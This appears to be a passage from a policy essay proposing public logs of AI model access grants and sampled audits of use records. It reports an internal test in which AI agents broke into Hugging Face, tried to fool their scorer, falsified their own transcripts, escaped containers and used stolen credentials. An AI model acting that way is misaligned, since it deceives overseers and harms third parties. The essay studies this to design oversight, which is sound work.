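Attackers already know some of the organizations with access, since OpenAI has published a few names and security vendors advertise their access. Anyone could guess most of the others in that group. Attackers would learn much more from seeing a regional water company on an open list, and such a company is also likely to have a smaller security team.

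Hiding every name would protect that company from attackers but leave it with only the lookup service against impostors. A reasonable compromise would treat grantees differently:

- Security vendors and other firms that sell services based on the models appear under their own names from the start.
- Utilities, hospitals and similar organisations appear as commitments, which the company opens a year after the grant ends.
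- Individuals appear as commitments, and the company never opens them without consent.

Individuals need separate treatment because European law gives people some rights to have their data erased, but nobody can erase an entry from an append-only log. If an entry identifies a person only by a salted hash, destroying every copy of the salt leaves the entry in place but prevents anyone from linking it to that person. A company could use the same method to hide an embarrassing grant to an organisation, so an outside auditor should keep a copy of the salts for organisations.

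The delay for utilities means the public might not see the name on a wrongful grant until more than a year after it was made, although Northwater could find out on the first day by asking.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects more broadly that restricting access to advanced models does more harm than good in the long run. If so, a log would document a bad policy. But governments and companies are restricting access anyway, and the paper also warns that access could become a tool of political leverage. A public record of which sectors and countries gain or lose access would be useful evidence for people who share that concern.

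### Where a refusal could act

Chrome refuses unlogged certificates on the visitor's own device. The nearest equivalent for access grants is the model service, the computers that receive a grantee's requests and run the model. It could work like this:

1. The AI company sends Northwater's entry to two logs, each of which a different outside organisation runs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, the counterpart of an SCT.
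3. The company attaches the receipts to Northwater's account.
4. When Northwater asks for an exploit, the model service checks the signatures, the tier and the end date.
5. If any check fails, the service treats Northwater as an ordinary user, and the model declines.

The check would take a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to answer. It would also enforce expiry dates, so access would stop on 1 June even if everyone forgot about the grant.

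It is hard to verify that the model service really refuses unlogged access. Anyone can test Chrome by visiting a site that has an unlogged certificate, but testing the model service would take an account with unlogged access, which only the AI company can create. An auditor could ask for one and see whether the model declined its requests. That would show that the check exists, but not that every route to the model goes through it. CrossCert's software also had a check, and its managers told staff to override it.

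Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, comes closest to a working precedent. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Apple's servers. Apple records a fingerprint of the software for those servers in a public, append-only log. The phone sends data only after the server proves, using keys in its hardware, that it is running software recorded in that log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can look for flaws.

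An AI company could adopt part of this by publishing the fingerprint of the software that checks receipts and having its servers prove that they run that version. Outsiders would then know that any server giving this proof had the check in place. If the company didn't want to publish all the software around its models, it could keep the part that checks receipts small and separate.

The rest of the Private Cloud Compute precedent doesn't carry over to access grants. Apple's design works because the phone refuses to use servers running unlogged software, and the phone's owner wants it to. With an access grant, the grantee is the one connecting to the server, and an impostor with an unlogged grant would have no reason to refuse a server that ignored the log. Somebody else, such as an auditor or the cloud company that owns the machines, would have to collect the servers' proofs. Apple also makes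 both the phone and the server and sets the rule, so Private Cloud Compute can show that a company is keeping a promise about its software, but not that anybody could have forced it to make the promise.

### Who could impose the rule

Cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's sell access to other companies' models. A platform could refuse to supply a permissive model to any customer without a logged grant. As with Chrome's refusal of unlogged certificates, a separate firm would enforce the rule. The rule could also help the AI companies, since OpenAI sees less of what customers do when they reach its models through another company's platform.

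But a platform can refuse only the customers who come through it. Customers who sign up with OpenAI directly would be unaffected unless the platform also required OpenAI to log access as a condition of renting its machines, which would put one of the platform's largest contracts at risk. OpenAI also lists the big cloud companies among those that should get its cyber models first, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so platforms would be enforcing the rule against their suppliers, their business partners and themselves. Google had conflicts of interest too, but hardly any CA could do without Chrome's users, whereas an AI company that disliked one platform's rule could move its sales to another.

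In June, the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models and got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. It could presumably have made OpenAI publish those customers' names too.

The government's legal position is weaker than that episode suggests. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and De Mooy argues that the government can't compel companies to hand over models without invoking a law such as the Defense Production Act. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relayed a CNBC story that partners in Glasswing and Daybreak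 might need government approval. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still made the decisions.

The administration has also shown little interest in publication. It has kept its review framework secret, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, but describes a programme that outsiders don't understand. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Government agencies may also be reluctant because they receive access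 themselves. Gold reported that OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted agencies, from federal departments to local offices, and some of them would object to being listed in a public log.

The government can keep information about threats secret and still publish its rules for access. De Mooy points out that American export controls have for decades relied on published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A later administration or Congress could do the same for AI access by publishing the criteria and totals but withholding the names of sensitive grantees. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained in June that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law or oversight.

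**State audit laws** would work differently, because an auditor can look inside the company. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, but the governor vetoed it. De Mooy also mentions independent audits in a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that run these programmes, are both based in San Francisco, so California alone could reach them.

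An auditor could compare the log with the accounts that actually have restricted access, which readers of the log cannot do. If the log showed 4,096 grants in force and the company's systems showed 4,110, at least 14 accounts would need explaining. This task suits an auditor better than the ones that failed at DigiNotar and Symantec, because it needs no sampling and little judgement, only two complete lists and someone to verify that the company's list is complete. But a yearly audit could find an unlogged grant 11 months after an impostor began using it, and a fine would come even later, whereas Chrome refuses an unlogged certificate on the first visit.

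The AI companies could agree on a common log. OpenAI already wants companies to share information about abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A shared log of grants would also make it easier for OpenAI to recognise an impostor whom Anthropic had caught, if the same name turned up. A company that published its grantees alone would be giving competitors its customer list, and a joint rule would remove that obstacle by exposing every company's customers equally.

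An agreement among AI companies to log their access grants would be hard to enforce. Anthropic can't block a grant that OpenAI made, and expulsion from an industry body is a mild punishment compared with a certificate authority losing every Chrome user. The companies would also have to be careful about competition law, since a joint decision on whom to refuse could look like a boycott. It would probably be safer for each company to make its own decisions and publish them in a common format.

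In October OpenAI asked governments to put security duties on AI developers, the services that host their models, and users. A law of that kind could easily include a duty to log access grants, which would also bind hosting services that no AI company controls. Until such a law exists, AI companies could start by logging grants for their most permissive tiers, which have the fewest entries and would give an impostor the most access.

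## How the use of granted access could be audited

Northwater's log entry would include the condition that it may test only its own systems, but readers of the log couldn't tell whether it complied. Somebody would have to check its use records, which contain what its staff asked the model to do and what the model did. AI companies already scan such records for misuse. In August OpenAI listed monitoring among its controls for Daybreak and promised to improve it within weeks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse of AI models, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gives no figures. Outsiders can't check either company's monitoring, and publishing the records would do more harm than good.

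### Why outsiders can't judge a session

A certificate contains a name, and the name's owner knows whether they ordered the certificate. But if Northwater's engineers ask a model to search their control software for flaws, the record contains the company's source code and a list of unfixed flaws. If Northwater hires a penetration tester, whose job is to break into clients' systems with their permission, the tester's records will also contain Northwater's data, which the tester has probably promised in writing to keep secret.

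Even someone who could read the record might not be able to tell whether a request was legitimate, because a request for an exploit reads the same whether the sender wants to test a patch or break into a hospital. Houze of OpenAI, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, explained that requests which each look like ordinary research can turn out to be a cyberattack when read together. Some misusers also probe the safeguards repeatedly or spread their work over several accounts, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic notes that customers' credentials can be stolen, so an attacker may be sending requests through an honest grantee's account.

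The owner of a target could often confirm whether a test was authorised. A hospital knows whether it ordered a test, just as Google knew it hadn't ordered the Thawte certificate, but the hospital never sees the session. An audit could partly make up for this. OpenAI already advises Daybreak users to specify which systems and actions they have authorised. If Northwater filed that list with the AI company beforehand, a program could compare it with the addresses in every session, and an auditor could ask the owners of any doubtful ones. An impostor could put a victim's address on the list, but the victim would then be among the owners the auditor might ask. The comparison wouldn't help with work that has no visible target, such as writing malware or studying a copy of somebody's software.

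### A sampled audit, step by step

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have proposed an audit of use records by outsiders. The following design is an illustration. It combines salted commitments with random sampling, so that an approved auditor reads a few records in full and the public reads none:

1. When an engineer at Northwater finishes a session with the restricted model, the AI company closes the record. It contains the requests, the answers, the commands the model ran and their results, and the number of Northwater's grant in the access log.
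2. The company hashes the record together with a random salt, and stores the record, the salt and the hash.
3. Every night the company builds a Merkle tree from the day's hashes. It sends the root and the number of sessions to an outside log, which publishes both and returns a signed receipt.
4. At the end of the month, a public lottery draw on a date fixed in advance supplies a random number. The auditor hashes that number with 1, then with 2, and so on. Dividing each result by the month's total of sessions leaves a remainder, which is the number of a session to open.
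5. The company hands over the chosen records, their salts and the hashes that lead to the published roots. The auditor recomputes the roots to confirm that nobody has changed the records.
6. The auditor reads the records, compares them with the conditions of the grant, and asks grantees or target owners about doubtful cases.
7. The auditor publishes how many records it opened, how many the company couldn't produce, how many contained misuse, and what happened to those grants.

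The lottery has to come after the roots are public, because if the company knew the sample earlier, an employee could rewrite embarrassing records before committing to them. Anyone can repeat the calculation in step 4, so the auditor can't skip a session without being noticed.

The outside log in step 3 wouldn't need new technology. The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) working group applies the idea behind certificate logs to signed statements about other products. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's basic design and became an IETF specification, RFC 9943, in June 2026. A supplier signs a statement about a product and registers it with a "transparency service", which keeps it in a checkable data structure such as a Merkle tree. The IETF's stated goal is better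 "auditability and accountability" for such statements. An AI company could sign a nightly statement containing the day's root.

The remaining standards are well advanced. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a standard way for programs to communicate with these services was with the editors who prepare the final text, and the IETF's steering group was due to discuss a format for receipts on 17 December 2026. But a supplier can sign and register a false statement, so the auditor would still have to read the records.

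### How much a sample catches

Suppose the auditor opens a fraction f of all sessions, and k sessions contain misuse. Each bad session escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If grantees run 50,000 sessions a month, the sample sizes and chances are:

| Share opened | Sessions to read | 1 bad session | 10 bad sessions | 100 bad sessions |
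|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 26% | 13,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A random 1% sample of sessions would probably catch a large campaign and miss a small one. If 300 of a month's 50,000 sessions (0.6%) were bad, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident only that there were fewer than about 300 bad sessions that month.

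These figures assume that the auditor recognises misuse on reading it. If the auditor recognises only half of it, the 1% sample is only as effective as a 0.5% sample. The chance of catching at least one of 100 bad sessions then falls from 63% to 39%, and for ten bad sessions it falls from 10% to 5%.

The auditor is much more likely to catch misuse if it uses the company's own alerts. Suppose the company's software flags 1,000 of the 50,000 sessions, including eight of the ten bad ones. The auditor opens a random half of the flagged sessions and a random 1% of the others, 990 in all. The chance of catching at least one bad session is 1 − 0.5^8 × 0.99^2, or more than 99%. This depends on the software flagging the right sessions, so the auditor still needs the 1% sample of unflagged sessions. That sample can reveal misuse that the company's monitoring missed, which outsiders currently have no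 way to learn about.

Reading single sessions won't help much if an attacker has split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The auditor could instead pick some grantees at random each month and read everything they did that month. If 100 organisations had the most permissive tier and the auditor picked five a month, each would have a 46% chance of being picked at least once in a year. The auditor could easily miss a particular attacker, but would see how the sessions of the grantees it picked fit together.

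An audit also comes too late to stop an attack. If the monthly sample turns up an attack on a hospital, the company can end the grant and warn the hospital, possibly weeks after the break-in.

### What happened when outsiders read OpenAI's records

The closest thing to a trial of such an audit took place in summer 2026, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

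The three investigators were examining a known incident, so the case doesn't show whether a random sample would have found it, and no customer's secrets were at stake. But it does give an idea of the work an audit could take. Even if all three had worked all six days, each would have had about 72 extremely long transcripts a day, so they left most of the reading to AI. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, a monthly sample of 500 sessions would cost about $150,000. Ordinary sessions are presumably much shorter, and an auditor would ask simpler questions about them, so the actual cost would probably be lower.

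The reading changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to a security benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions.

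AI reviewers can understate misconduct. For its analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models being tested. A reader commenting on a forum version of the report quoted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a change, with a misleading description, to a private Hugging Face project. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious, and a second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. An auditor of access grants could use another company's model instead, but then a second AI company would process the defenders' secrets.

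OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove any non-public information, and the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version contained over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

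OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they had raised problems with the data, and the investigators published unflattering findings, so one commenter went too far in concluding that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the objection to the terms is sound. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and ideally have independent researchers investigate the worst. Under a sampled audit, companies should have to give the auditor access as a condition of offering restricted models, so that they can't respond to a bad report by declining the next visit.

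### Missing and false records

Commitments can show that a record was changed, but not that a record was never made. If an employee switches off recording for one customer, that customer's unrecorded activity has no hash to check, and every published root is still correct.

Signed receipts would help expose some missing records. At the end of each session, the model service could give Northwater a signed receipt with the grant number, a running session number and the record's hash. Northwater could later ask for proof that the hash was in that night's tree. Hicks cites Chase and Meiklejohn's analysis of certificate logs, which established that participants can prove a log broke its promise but can't fabricate such proof against a log that kept it. With the same guarantees here, a company couldn't deny a session it had signed for, and a resentful customer couldn't invent one. Receipts wouldn't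 expose a missing record if the grantee had used the session to attack somebody, because the grantee would never present the receipt.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, so auditors could check the committed records against invoices. Suppose Northwater's invoice for March covers 41 million tokens and its committed records add up to 38 million. The auditor would ask whether the missing 3 million came from failed requests or whether somebody had deleted a record. Invoices are good evidence because the company loses money if it leaves out a sale and the customer complains if it adds one. They don't cover free use, such as the METR credits, or internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. For those, the auditor could compare the records with the computing time logged on the company's machines.

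| Problem | Commitment | Receipt | Billing count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company changes a record later | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it only if the length changes |
| Company omits an honest grantee's session | No help | Detects it, if the grantee checks | Detects it |
| Company omits a session that the grantee also wants hidden | No help | No help | Detects it, if the use was billed |
| Record is false from the start | No help | No help | No help |

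AI agents have already tampered with records of their own actions. The agents in OpenAI's test believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some broke out of the container, the closed environment they worked in, and replaced part of the system that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed more skillful tampering.

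If OpenAI had published hashes of these transcripts, the hashes would have certified the false output too. So the company has to record commands at a point the model can't reach. It should also publish hashes of the record while the session is running, because some agents tried to trigger a reset of their container, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. There is no sign that they succeeded in the period under investigation. If the company hashed each step together with the previous hash and sent the latest hash to an outside log every minute, a reset would leave a published hash that matched no surviving record.

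A grantee's session is also hard to audit because the company may see only what the grantee's computer sends back. A grantee could tell the model that a hospital's server was the grantee's own test copy, and the record would accurately show what was said even though it was false.

### When the AI company keeps no records

Under zero data retention, an auditor would have no requests or answers to review. Anthropic tried to avoid this in June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as models for which the company keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that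 would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Thirty-day retention is also rather short for an audit. By the METR investigators' last visit, on 15 and 16 August, every record from the week of the attack was more than 30 days old. Anthropic makes an exception for records under safety investigation, but someone has to open the investigation before the records expire. With a monthly lottery draw, records from the first days of the month would be about to expire, so the auditor would need weekly draws or longer retention.

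Both companies have since offered a compromise. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the records stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for misuse across related sessions. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and the customer receives the details and may choose to share them. Anthropic's version stores the records in the customer's cloud account and alerts the customer's staff, without anyone at Anthropic needing to read the records.

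Sending alerts to the customer suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords. But if the customer is an impostor, the impostor receives the alert about their own attack. OpenAI would still know the alert's category and could suspend access, but it couldn't check whether the alert was right without the customer's help. Legitimate security work probably sets off many false alarms.

A sampled audit could still work, because the model service has to read each request to answer it. The service can hash each record with a salt, send the record and salt to Northwater for storage, and keep only the 32-byte hash. The hashes for 50,000 sessions would take up 1.6 megabytes. If the lottery picked one of Northwater's sessions, the auditor would ask Northwater for the record and salt, hash them, and compare the result with the published hash. Northwater would lose its access if it couldn't produce a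 match. A guilty grantee might choose to lose its access rather than reveal the record, but the auditor would then know whom to investigate.

Customers also have to trust the software that scans their records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the software must unlock the records to read them, and that neither company had explained how this fitted its promise that staff couldn't see them or published an independent audit of its design. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes a possible partial solution. Confidential computing keeps data in a sealed part of the processor while a program works on it. With remote attestation, the hardware proves which program is running, as Apple's servers do for iPhones. An auditor could then examine that program instead of relying on company policy. Tetali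 lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining difficulties.

When customers use the models through another company's platform, the evidence is split between the two companies. OpenAI offers models for both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Because OpenAI sees less of its users there, Amazon would have to hash the records and publish the roots, and the auditor would need the right to inspect Amazon's copies. The auditor would also get an independent count of use, since Amazon bills the customer and presumably pays OpenAI according to use. Partners who run the models for their own clients should add a client number to each record. Otherwise the auditor might see a security firm attacking a hospital and not know that the hospital had hired it.

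### What defenders would give up

The formula for the chance of catching misuse also gives the chance that the auditor will read an innocent organisation's work. If Northwater runs 200 sessions a month, a 1% sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of including at least one of them. At that rate, almost every busy security team would have a stranger reading about its weak points several times a year.

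An auditor that kept copies of the records would be a target for thieves. It could instead work on the company's premises, as METR did, and take no copies away. Any stored record is also open to legal demands. In the copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. Keeping records longer for audits would expose more of them to such demands.

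Hicks also cites research in which people who knew they were being watched hid what they did, and their work suffered. Security researchers who disliked the audit could switch to freely available models that nobody monitors. These defenders would lose the best tools, and the auditor could no longer see what they did. Attackers who had already switched would be unaffected.

The companies' software already scans these sessions, so a 1% audit would mainly add an outside human reader. It would also give the public its first independent figure for how often that software misses misuse. Britain has a precedent for letting outsiders inspect a sample of secret files. The body that audits police requests for telephone and internet data inspects a limited number of offices in person, and Hicks suggests that secure logs could make such audits larger and more efficient.

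The audit is probably not worth the intrusion for the Blue tier, since Blue approval hardly changes how much advanced attack work the model will do. It probably is worth it for Red and Anthropic's upper tiers, provided that grantees get some protection. If a record describes an unfixed flaw, the auditor could wait up to 90 days before opening it, as long as someone keeps the record that long. The hash would already be public, so nobody could change the record unnoticed during the delay. Grantees should also be able to reject an auditor who works for a competitor. Penetration testers would have to tell their clients about the audit in the contract, and a client who objected could ask the tester to work without the restricted models.
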